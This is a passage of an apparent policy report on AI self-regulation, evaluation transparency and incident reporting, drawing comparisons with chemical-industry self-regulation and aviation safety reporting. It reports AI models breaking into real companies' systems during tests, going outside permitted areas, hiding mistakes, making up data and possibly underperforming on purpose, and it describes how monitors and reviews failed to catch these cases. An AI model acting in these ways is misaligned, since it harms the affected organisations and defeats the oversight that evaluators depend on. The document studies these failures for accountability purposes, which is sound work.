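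Trump's argument is about reputation. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, report that he called the Accord "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other" because their businesses would be at stake if something went wrong. He has a point, because one company's openness can prompt another to search for problems, as when Anthropic looked for break-ins after OpenAI disclosed one. But a developer usually can't see inside a rival's systems, and it may not want to start trading accusations when it has problems too.

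Those involved disagreed about how much the Accord had achieved. Basu reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, was more satisfied and said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the Accord does not define who may carry out an audit, what makes an auditor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could hire a firm that helped design the controls it was checking. Another could limit the audit so tightly that it missed the main risks, and customers might still take a favourable report as approval of the whole model. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would benefit from a rule requiring accredited auditors, but the gap is real, and two of the six companies could meet the December deadline with audits of very different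 quality.

The task force has little power to close this gap. It has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force's leaders warned companies in October that they would not tolerate late notice of incidents or weak corrective action, but that their first official meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. That meeting began a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle the technology. The period will end in mid-February 2027, shortly after the Accord's last date.

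Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, notes that the task force's chair may also let the companies set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Such a body could define a proper audit and require members to publish the results. It would also need a way to punish members that refused, which the chemical industry struggled to do when it tried to regulate itself.

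### What happened in the chemical industry

In 1984 gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. A subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide ran the plant, and the disaster damaged the chemical industry's reputation. At the end of the decade the industry's main American trade association launched Responsible Care, a programme of codes on pollution, safety and dealing with neighbours. Companies had to adopt the programme to belong to the association, but the programme had no explicit sanctions for members that ignored its codes.

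King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register in which American plants report how much of each listed chemical they release. They weighted the chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. The data covered 1987 to 1996, so they could follow members and non-members from before the programme began.

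The members did not improve faster than the non-members, and some results suggested they improved more slowly. Companies with well-known names and heavier pollution tended to join. That makes sense if they wanted to repair their reputations, because a member that did little got the same public credit as one that spent heavily on cleaning up.

Companies were not randomly assigned to the programme, so those that joined may have faced harder or more expensive clean-ups. King and Lenox's measure of pollution would also miss improvements in areas such as emergency planning. But if the programme had greatly reduced emissions, ten years of data should have shown it. The association later required members to have outsiders certify their management systems, so it seems to have decided that the codes alone were not enough.

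King and Lenox could do this study only because Congress had required plants to report their emissions, whether or not they joined Responsible Care. AI has no comparable register. To find out in 2030 whether the Accord had reduced dangerous incidents, researchers would need incident counts for signatories and non-signatories, collected the same way and starting before September 2026. Otherwise, a pledge that made companies search harder for incidents could look like a failure because they would find more of them.

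The small number of AI developers could make self-regulation easier. Six companies can watch each other more closely than hundreds of chemical manufacturers could, and each has a larger stake in the industry's reputation. But a threat to expel one of the six might not be believable, because expulsion would leave a large part of frontier AI development outside the pledge.

### Promises under inspection

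In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) asked when companies keep a promise to regulate themselves. They studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Under a federal policy, a company that found, reported and corrected its own environmental violations could get a lighter penalty. Some facilities committed themselves to self-policing by using the policy. Short and Toffel compared how well facilities complied with the law afterwards, and looked at what distinguished those that had kept the commitment.

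Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators closely monitored them and their competitors, and when the facilities had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment. These findings are compatible, because a company that signs up to escape a specific threat may do just enough to remove it, whereas regular inspection gives it a reason to keep its promise after the threat has passed. Facilities with poor compliance records, which most needed to improve, were significantly less likely to follow through at all.

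The facilities in this study already had legal limits on their pollution, and inspectors could visit them. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation could supplement such enforcement but not replace it. Their study was observational, and frequently inspected facilities may have differed from others in ways the records did not capture. It is still more relevant to AI than a simple comparison of companies with and without a pledge, because it considers the conditions around a pledge separately from the pledge itself.

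The Accord meets one of those conditions. Trump has resisted new AI safety rules, so the companies did not sign under an explicit threat of regulation, though they had just been through a run of embarrassing incidents. The other condition, surveillance, is mostly missing. The task force doesn't inspect developers, and the outside auditors will work for the companies they check. An auditor with full access could provide some surveillance, particularly if it had the right to publish its findings and the company could not replace it for doing so. The December commitments include neither protection.

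## Can outsiders check the evaluation results that developers publish?

The largest AI developers publish hundreds of pages about their models, but outsiders can rarely use this material to check a result. Developers give scores and arguments but usually leave out the test questions, the model's answers and much of how they ran the test. Reviewers who saw private evidence have mostly agreed with the developer that the risk was low, but they have also found errors and weak arguments. The best-documented reviews all concern Anthropic.

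### What system cards and risk reports contain

System cards typically report how often a model misbehaved and how it scored on tests of dangerous skills, and some include a summary by an outside evaluator. For the Claude Mythos 5.1 card, METR (2026) drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text.

A risk report covers several models at once, including some that the company has not released. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, is 186 pages long. Its chapter on misalignment divides the argument into eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly and that the company would probably limit the harm if they tried. A reviewer can accept one claim and reject another, which is hard to do with a single verdict of "low risk".

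Risk reports can also reveal failures that outsiders would struggle to find by testing a model. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026), the filters that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons did not run on Anthropic's human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logs. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms and generated roughly 133 million exchanges.

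Anthropic later used a model to search the conversations, and the model flagged 1,197 of them as high risk. All but 62 of those came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety testing. An outsider testing the public version of Claude during those months would not have discovered the problem.

Neither type of document usually gives enough detail about elicitation, the effort testers put into bringing out a model's abilities. The same model may score much higher with better tools, more attempts or extra training. A low score after little effort is poor evidence of safety, but in the published document it looks the same as a low score after weeks of work.

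A model might also underperform on purpose. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5, it used AI to review the model's reasoning and concluded that deliberate underperformance was unlikely, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", which made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. A reader with only the scores would have had neither the model's reasoning nor OpenAI's answers to check.

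System cards rarely cover models that only staff use. Anthropic's August report disclosed one such model, called Model 2, that the company had no plans to release. These models matter because staff can use them to build the next generation months before the public hears of them, if it ever does.

### Checking one published claim

Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's automated tests of autonomy, so the company relied mainly on an internal survey to assess it. The survey asked 16 members of staff whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote, "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined." The company concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low.

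To check the sentence, an outsider would need:

- the exact question and the answers that staff could choose from
- how Anthropic picked the 16 people, and how long each had used the model
- everyone's first answer
- any messages in which Anthropic asked people to explain or reconsider
- some evidence that staff are good at predicting this kind of thing.

METR got some information about Anthropic's staff survey under a nondisclosure agreement, and describes what it found in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. The lowest answer staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at 1% would have ticked the same box as someone who put it at 45%, so even a unanimous result could not show that the chance was very low. The survey also opened by telling staff that Anthropic would use it to rule the threshold in or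 out, and the key table asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording might have nudged people towards lower answers.

Anthropic disclosed in the Opus 4.6 system card that five of the 16 people had at first given a higher answer. It contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these conversations. It learned that one of the five never directly answered the question, so the accurate count was 15 people below 50% and one unknown.

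In its original review, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR would probably have disagreed with that conclusion based on the report alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 was automating a scientific field. In an updated review, METR assumed that Anthropic would correct the miscount.

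This took a specialist team two months, from 6 March to 8 May, even though it already had answers to more than two dozen questions from an earlier review. Few academics could do the same using only the public documents. Just publishing the survey's questions would have let any reader spot the 50% problem.

Outsiders know even less about another Anthropic survey, which apparently found that the Mythos model made staff four times as productive. Redwood Research complains in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that there is virtually no public information about how Anthropic ran the survey or what it means by the figure. The meaning matters a great deal because different measures of speedup can give very different figures. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in informal polls in October, Anthropic staff said on average that the best internal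 model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR estimated that the models themselves were improving about twice as fast.

### Scoring developers on openness

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the longest-running attempt to measure what AI companies disclose. Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities score each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators, on topics including training data, energy use and safety tests. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the third edition and appears to be the latest.

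| Edition | Companies scored | Where the information came from | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Public documents | 37 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Reports from the companies | 58 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Reports from seven companies, researchers' searches for six | 41 |

The rise and fall partly reflect changes in method. In 2024 the companies could earn points by giving the researchers unpublished information, and they did so for 16.6 indicators on average. In 2025 the researchers rewrote the indicators and made several harder to meet. So the 17-point fall does not prove that developers became more secretive.

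There are signs that developers have become less open. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies the team contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier. Some also stopped publishing information they used to share. In 2024, AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, disclosed how much computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

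The overall score is a poor measure of safety disclosures because a company can earn most of its points on other subjects. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Wan's team found that companies tend to publish evaluation results for both abilities and risks, but with too little detail about their methods for outsiders to reproduce the tests. Only some companies let third parties assess a model before release.

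No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. If a model saw the questions during training, it may score well only because it remembers the answers. Outsiders can't check for overlap because developers keep the training data secret. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* gives Anthropic points for three of the first 18 indicators, all of which concern training data. Anthropic said it didn't answer 11 of the others because the information was proprietary.

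Companies' safety frameworks are not much more help to anyone trying to replicate a test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best score on each criterion would get 54%, so most companies could improve a lot by copying their rivals.

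The criteria cover much more than replication, and the team scored companies' written promises rather than their actions. But the main weakness it found was vague wording, such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", which would also undermine a promise to let outsiders rerun tests.

### Releasing the model first

Sometimes there is no system or model card to check when a model comes out. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 but did not publish a model card for it until 16 April, and that first card was short. Google told TechCrunch that it had waited because it considered the release experimental.

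OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April without a system card and said the model didn't need one because it was not a frontier model. After criticism, the company included GPT-4.1 on a web page of safety results launched in May. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July and published a model card dated 20 August. In the meantime, an adviser to xAI said the company had tested the model for dangerous abilities, but the results were not public.

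OpenAI's explanation is the most reasonable of these, because a model weaker than one the company has already tested probably adds little risk. OpenAI could say so in a one-page note that includes the supporting scores. Google's explanation is much less convincing, since calling a release experimental does not make it safer for its users. Requiring developers to publish results as soon as any member of the public can use a model would make it harder to use such labels as an excuse.

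### What outside reviewers add

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports five times. For the first review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could judge whether the redacted passages supported the company's claims. But METR had to trust many of Anthropic's answers, and its reviewers warned that their methods would not work if a developer tried to game the review.

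In March 2026, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe through sabotage was very low but not negligible, though it thought several of the company's supporting claims were weak without more experiments. As in its May review, METR was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. Developers don't have this evidence when they decide whether to release a model, and they never get it for models that they only use internally.

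The criticism in November concerned how Anthropic had worded a finding. In the public version of the August report, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". According to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two in the private version and said the true figure could plausibly be higher than two. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

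Anthropic's wording was true but misleading. METR thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its early warning threshold, so readers needed to know how close the estimate was to that threshold. Only someone who had seen both versions could have pointed out that the wording was misleading.

METR's own figures are uncertain too. In its main analysis, METR estimated that benchmark scores had recently improved 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and its staff did not all agree. METR acknowledged that, because of the redactions, outsiders had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

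Reviews are also published late. Anthropic's August report covered the period up to 15 July, and METR published its two reviews of the report on 20 October and 5 November. By then METR had already helped assess two newer models, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, before their release, and it had to work much faster on those. For Mythos 5.1, METR relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also ran a few tests of its own during ten business days of access.

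METR does not accept payment for its assessments, but it depends on developers for access. METR lists 15 reports on specific models or groups of models, 12 of which it produced in partnership with the developers. The other three concern Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can download and test without permission, although outside evaluators still lack the developers' private records.

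In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. Both loosened some safeguards for the tests and published their findings on 27 August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped too readily with misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of questions in a test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often but gave more wrong answers.

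A rival has the expertise to run such tests and little reason to be lenient. But each company used its own tests, so the exercise did not check the scores in the other's system cards. OpenAI cautioned that a fair comparison was difficult because each company knew its own models far better than the other's. Rivals can also cut off each other's access. In late July Anthropic ended OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude in a dispute over its terms of service, although it said that access for safety testing would continue.

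Finding a problem also helps only if somebody fixes it. Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examined 449 evaluation reports by governments, academics and other evaluators since March 2023. The researchers identified 179 findings of significant risk and looked for a public response from the developer to each. They counted a response only if the company described a specific and proportionate fix, such as a new safeguard, and said that the finding had prompted it. They found no such response to 154 of the findings (86%).

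The true rate of fixes is probably higher than 14%, because a company may fix a flaw quietly or without crediting the person who found it. Secrecy can be sensible while a flaw is still open, but outsiders then have to repeat the test to find out whether it was fixed. Governments did not make up for this. The researchers found that 40 of 211 adverse findings had some effect on policy, and only one case involved binding action.

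### Good and bad reasons to withhold

Developers have a good reason not to put every test question online, because later models may train on them. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that about 34% of the tasks in HCAST, a set of tests that METR uses to measure AI agents, have public solutions. A developer could publish a few examples and deposit the rest with an outside body that reruns the test on request, then publish the full test after retiring it. Even while it withholds questions, the developer can report how it checked its training data for overlap with them.

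Publishing some tests in full would also help attackers. A transcript of a model breaking into a computer through an unknown flaw shows an attacker how to do the same, and a good answer to a question about making a pathogen could be more dangerous. For software flaws, the developer can delay publishing the transcript until the software's maker has fixed the flaw. For biology, it can give the transcripts to a government institute or vetted specialists, and publish only the score, the general subject and how human experts did. Disclosing how many attempts the model had or who graded the answers seems safe.

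Competition is the hardest objection to answer. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's assessment harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. If he is right, publishing them could increase the risk that METR was trying to measure. A developer could publish some of these details once rivals have caught up. It could also let a second evaluator see the same evidence, so that the public has more than one judgement to rely on.

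Competition is not a good reason for everything that Anthropic left out, however. The company could have written "about two" in August without explaining how it got there. METR published the figure of 1.97 in November, in a review that Anthropic had the right to redact, so the number was evidently not too secret to publish by then. None of the three reasons applies to the staff survey, because the missing details would have taught rivals little.

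### Proposed reporting standards

The most detailed proposal is for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) developed it in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, after consulting 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies. They ask developers to report six things about each test:

1. which threat the test is meant to measure
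2. how the developer built the test and graded the answers
3. how hard the testers tried to bring out the ability
4. how the model performed
5. how people or other comparison groups performed
6. how the developer got from the result to its conclusion.

Answering these questions would have exposed much of what was wrong with Anthropic's survey, even though the survey was not a biology test. A developer required to explain how it got from the survey responses to "very low" risk would have had to address the 50% option. Answering all six questions also takes little work, since the staff who ran a test already know most of the answers.

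Developers would still disagree about which results are alarming. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) argue in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that companies' thresholds differ so much that third parties struggle to verify whether a model has crossed one, or to compare what different companies require. They propose common minimum thresholds. For cyber and biological misuse, these would depend on expected harm, which is roughly the chance of an attack multiplied by the damage it would do. The estimates would be rough, but a common minimum would stop a company from choosing a threshold that its own model happens to fall below.

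A standard could also cover what happens after the test. The Belfer Center researchers recommend formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing problems and verifying the fixes, like those regulators use for food, drugs and transport. For example, a developer might have 30 days to say whether it has fixed a flaw, disputes the finding or accepts the risk. One voluntary precedent involves gpt-oss, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. METR's *Updates* lists a summary of METR's recommendations on OpenAI's tests of the model, along with OpenAI's follow-up.

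Most of these measures would only improve declared sharing unless somebody checked developers' answers. Thousands of *PLOS ONE* authors met the journal's rule with the same stock sentence, and developers could fill in a form the same way. If outside reviewers reran a few tests from each system card without saying in advance which ones, developers would have a reason to keep all their records in order.

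## What gets organisations to report their own incidents?

Outsiders can see when a developer releases a model without a system card, but the developer may be the only one who knows about an incident. A company that hides three break-ins looks the same as one that had none. Reporting also means admitting a mistake, which customers, prosecutors and victims can hold against the company.

American aviation protects people who report their own mistakes, and it receives about 100,000 reports a year. AI has no comparable system. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all acknowledged that models under test had entered real organisations' systems, but in most cases a victim, an outside tester or a journalist already knew.

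### How aviation gets people to report

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its way into Dulles airport, near Washington, after its crew and air traffic control misunderstood each other. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. The United pilots told their company, but it had no way to share the warning with other airlines (NASA, 2021).

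The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976 to fill that gap. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, pays for it. NASA runs it, so pilots send their confessions to an agency that can't punish them. Air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others can report too. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens to a report:

1. The reporter describes the event on a form. A strip at the top holds the reporter's name and address.
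2. Two analysts read the report within five working days. If they see a hazard, they can send an alert, without names, to whoever has the authority to fix it.
3. An analyst may phone the reporter to clarify something.
4. NASA removes everything that identifies the reporter and sends back the strip as proof that the report arrived.
5. Analysts code the most useful reports for a public database, and NASA destroys the originals.

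The strip is valuable because the FAA will not fine a pilot or suspend their licence if the violation was accidental, the pilot reported it within ten days of the event or of learning about it, and the pilot had no other violation on record in the past five years. The FAA may still find that the pilot broke a rule. The waiver does not cover crimes, accidents or cases that show a pilot is unfit to fly. According to the FAA's *Business Rules*, NASA forwards reports of crimes to the FAA and the Department of Justice, and reports of accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes.

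A pilot therefore has a reason to report before finding out whether anyone noticed the mistake. But this works only because the FAA can punish pilots who stay silent. An AI developer that faces no penalty for a security lapse would gain nothing from a waiver.

The system received about 400 reports a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023. By the end of that year it had received 2,068,784 reports and sent 7,436 alerts, or about one for every 278 reports. NASA cannot order anyone to act on an alert, but some recipients do. Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted marking that was hard to see in bad weather, and an FAA office promised to correct a chart that conflicted with another. These fixes are modest, and it is hard to show how many accidents they prevented.

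Confidentiality limits what researchers can learn from the reports. They cannot interview the reporter or match the report to the flight's records, and nobody else can once NASA has destroyed the original. Fewer than 20% of reports enter the database. The totals are also a poor measure of danger. Reports fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the fleet, and then recovered as people resumed flying. A reference article, *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, advises caution about any statistical claim based only on how common a type of report is.

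Accident reporting, by contrast, is compulsory. CFI Notebook's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program*, a guide for flight instructors, explains that operators must notify the Safety Board of certain occurrences, even if they have filed a confidential report with NASA. The Safety Board can examine the wreckage, question the crew and name the airline. Compulsory reporting suits crashes because they are hard to hide. But only the crew may know about a near miss, so protecting them is likely to produce more reports than threatening them.

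AI developers have near misses, such as a model trying and failing to leave its test environment, and also something like accidents, such as a model breaking into another company's systems. But anonymity would be harder to arrange for them than for pilots, whose reports are each one of thousands. There are only a handful of AI developers, so readers could often guess which one had filed a report, even with every name removed.

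### Databases built from news stories

Most public records of AI incidents are based on news reports. The AI Incident Database, which launched in 2020, lets anyone submit a news article or other public account, and its editors group the accounts that describe the same event. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that gathers news stories and uses AI to summarise and classify them.

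Collecting incidents from news reports works reasonably well for harm that happens in public, such as a faked video of a politician. It fails for incidents inside a company, because the databases have nothing to collect until someone discloses them. In May 2026, Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies during a test. Google confirmed this on 18 September (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*), so a database that relied on news would have missed the incident for about four months.

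The entries can also be unreliable. Two entries in the OECD monitor apparently describe the same break-in by a Meta model, so anyone counting entries would count it twice. They also leave unclear how serious it was. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) mentions modifications to the other company's systems, but according to OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026), no damage occurred.

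The monitor also mixes actual and potential harm. OECD's *Google Gemini AI Vulnerable to ASCII Smuggling Attacks, No Fix Planned* (2025) classifies a flaw that a researcher demonstrated in Gemini as an incident because it could lead to data theft or fraud. Such flaws belong in a database, but under a separate heading from events that hurt someone.

### What developers tell each other

Companies may tell competitors things they would not tell the public. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities in their models, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm. Its members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

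A private channel lets one developer warn the others about a flaw before attackers learn of it, and staff can be more candid when customers are not listening. But the agreement left out xAI, Mistral and every Chinese developer, as well as academics, testing firms and potential victims such as Hugging Face. Outsiders cannot count what the members exchange or tell whether a warning led anyone to act.

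All four developers that acknowledged break-ins in 2026 were parties to the agreement, but Anthropic says OpenAI's public disclosure prompted its search for similar cases and mentions no private warning. This is the only documented case of one developer's disclosure prompting another's search, though the Forum may have passed on information that remains confidential.

### Flaws that outsiders find

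A researcher who finds a serious problem in somebody else's model often has nowhere obvious to report it. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman, Appel et al., 2025) proposes three remedies. Researchers would use a standard flaw report, so that developers could more easily reproduce the problem and judge its urgency. Developers would run disclosure programmes that cover much more than conventional security bugs and give legal protection to researchers who follow the rules. A shared system would pass each report to everyone the flaw might affect.

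That last proposal matters because a trick that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others. Without coordination, a researcher who finds such a trick has to contact every developer separately, and companies that build products on the models may never hear about it. Software security has had coordinators for this purpose for decades.

Developers could reasonably worry about a flood of poor reports, especially now that AI can write them in seconds. A standard form would help if it required the exact model version and the steps to reproduce the flaw, since staff could quickly reject reports whose steps did not work. The form would not make developers fix anything, and the Belfer Center found that they seldom publicly report a fix. Outsiders also can't report most of what happens inside a developer's own test environments, because they don't have access to it.

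### Who forced the disclosures of 2026?

The first public account of the 2026 break-ins came from a victim. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an AI agent had entered its systems and that the company did not know which model was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that the models were its own. OpenAI's security team had noticed the activity too, so the company might have come forward anyway. But Hugging Face had already told the public and the police, which made silence much riskier for OpenAI.

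OpenAI's early accounts gave little detail. Fortune (2026) contrasted a 23-page report from Hugging Face, to which OpenAI had contributed, with OpenAI's own update of seven bullet points. OpenAI followed with a full technical report on 26 August, in which it disclosed something no outsider could have discovered, that training had sometimes rewarded models for getting around obstacles in unintended ways.

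The August report also described warnings that OpenAI had missed. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), an internal team had seen agents going online without permission about two months before the company acknowledged the break-in. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and on-call staff decided the test could continue. These events resemble the United crew's near miss in 1974, except that OpenAI already had the information it needed to act, without another company having to share it. Sharing the warning could still have prompted other developers to check their own tests sooner.

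Disclosing incidents exposed developers to legal and commercial risks. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in the week of the technical report, and other states told it to preserve documents. The industry analyst Patrick Moorhead predicts that the incidents will hurt the developers' business with customers (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*). A company that didn't disclose its incidents avoided both problems for as long as nobody found out.

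Anthropic's first three incidents are the best evidence for voluntary reporting. No outsider was forcing the company to publish. It started searching on 23 July, found all three the next day and told the affected organisations on 27 July. It published its account on 30 July, six days after the discovery, although the earliest incident dated from April.

An outside review helped uncover the fourth incident. Anthropic found it in August while gathering transcripts for METR, and disclosed it in September. METR had not asked about the incident, and Anthropic's own search had missed it.

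All four incidents took place in tests built by Irregular, a cybersecurity testing firm. Anthropic told Irregular about its first three on 27 July. Irregular says it notified all the relevant developers in late July, so Anthropic's search probably brought the other cases to light. OpenAI, Meta and Google heard about similar incidents from the same firm at about the same time, which makes them unusually good to compare.

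OpenAI heard from Irregular on 29 July and published an account on 4 August. The Information's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* was the first to report Meta's incident. Meta then confirmed it on 5 August, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Meta promised a "full retrospective" but gave no date. In *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, Huo (2026) called Meta's first statement "very brief and vague".

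Google waited about seven weeks to disclose the incidents, until *The Wall Street Journal* reported them. Google did not name the companies or the model, according to TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests, and Google kept it quiet* (2026). In a statement quoted by Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Google said the model had stopped once it realised the systems were real, that nothing was damaged and that it did not regard the behaviour as misalignment.

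It is reasonable to delay disclosure until victims know and testers have fixed the fault. But that does not explain the end of the delay, because Sabin reports that by 18 September Irregular had resolved all known issues "weeks ago". Google could also argue that a harmless event did not merit an announcement, but aviation collects reports of harmless events because the next one may not be harmless. Google's explanation also needs checking, since Anthropic too first blamed its incidents mainly on the test set-up, then changed its mind after rerunning the models.

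The comparison is limited because OpenAI was already under intense scrutiny over Hugging Face, which may be why it moved so quickly. Meta may also have been preparing to publish when the story broke.

Developers have even less choice about reporting an incident when the tester publishes its own findings. The UK AI Security Institute noticed on 28 July that models in its tests had gone outside the permitted area, and stopped the tests within about an hour. It told OpenAI on 3 August, and both organisations published accounts the next day. OpenAI (2026) attributes two of the 19 events to its own model and the rest to another developer's. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in the institute's tests.

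| Incident | Who found it | Time until the developer disclosed it | Outsiders who already knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | Hugging Face and OpenAI, separately | 5 days after the victim's announcement | The public |
| OpenAI, government test | UK AI Security Institute | 1 day after the institute told it | The institute |
| OpenAI, Irregular test | Irregular | 6 days after Irregular told it | Irregular |
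| Anthropic, first three | Anthropic | 6 days after discovery | Apparently nobody |
| Anthropic, fourth | Anthropic | Found in August, disclosed in September | Apparently nobody |
| Meta, Irregular test | Apparently Irregular | About a week after Irregular told it | Irregular and The Information |
| Google, Irregular test | Irregular | About seven weeks after Irregular told it | Irregular and *The Wall Street Journal* |

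In five of the table's seven rows, someone outside the company could have revealed the incident. Only Anthropic's two rows, and a few lesser cases that OpenAI found during its own review, are evidence that developers will report something nobody else knows about. This evidence is biased, because an incident that no outsider has noticed enters the table only if the developer reports it. The table will therefore always show a 100% disclosure rate for such incidents, however many go unreported.

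An independent search would give a better estimate of the share of serious incidents that a developer doesn't report. If a reviewer found ten in a random sample of the developer's logs, and the developer had already reported four of them, that would suggest it was missing or hiding more than half. The reviewer would need the original alerts and staff messages to tell whether the developer had missed the incidents or hidden them.

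Some developers are trying to make reporting routine. In September OpenAI published six further reports about models that hid mistakes or made up data, and set out how it would report such cases in future (Constantin, 2026, *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*). It also introduced a process for reporting safety issues internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Anthropic has promised regular publications with clear criteria for what it reports and when. Published criteria would make it possible to tell when a report is late, but each company writes its own and can change them.

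### What a useful report would contain

Two days after Meta acknowledged its incident, Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester wrote to the company asking for a time-stamped history, the model's full instructions, complete transcripts and details of any earlier incident, among other things (Office of Senator Blunt Rochester, 2026). Her list would make a good first draft of a standard reporting form. The version below adds fields that the other 2026 disclosures show to be necessary.

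| Field | What the developer should state | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Whether the account is preliminary or final, and what has changed since the last version | Public |
| Dates | When the incident began, when staff first noticed a problem, and when they told victims, authorities and the public | Public |
| Discovery | Who found the incident and how | Public |
| Model | Its name and version or, if unreleased, how its abilities compare with those of a named model | Public |
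| Setting | Whether it was a test or ordinary use, which safeguards were off, and who ran and approved the test | Public, except staff names |
| Instructions | The full prompt, including any limits on where the model could go | Public, without victims' names |
| Actions | What the model did, step by step | Public summary; technical details only for victims and investigators until they fix the flaws |
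| Harm | How many organisations the model affected, what it reached and what damage it did | Public; victims' names only with their consent |
| Transcripts | The complete record of what the model wrote and did | Outside investigators; an edited copy for the public |
| Cause | The developer's explanation, the evidence for it and how confident it is | Public |
| Earlier warnings | Previous alarms or similar events, and how staff responded | Public |
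| Search | Which records staff searched, how they did it and what they left out | Public |
| Fixes | What the developer has changed or will change, with dates | Public, except details that would help attackers |

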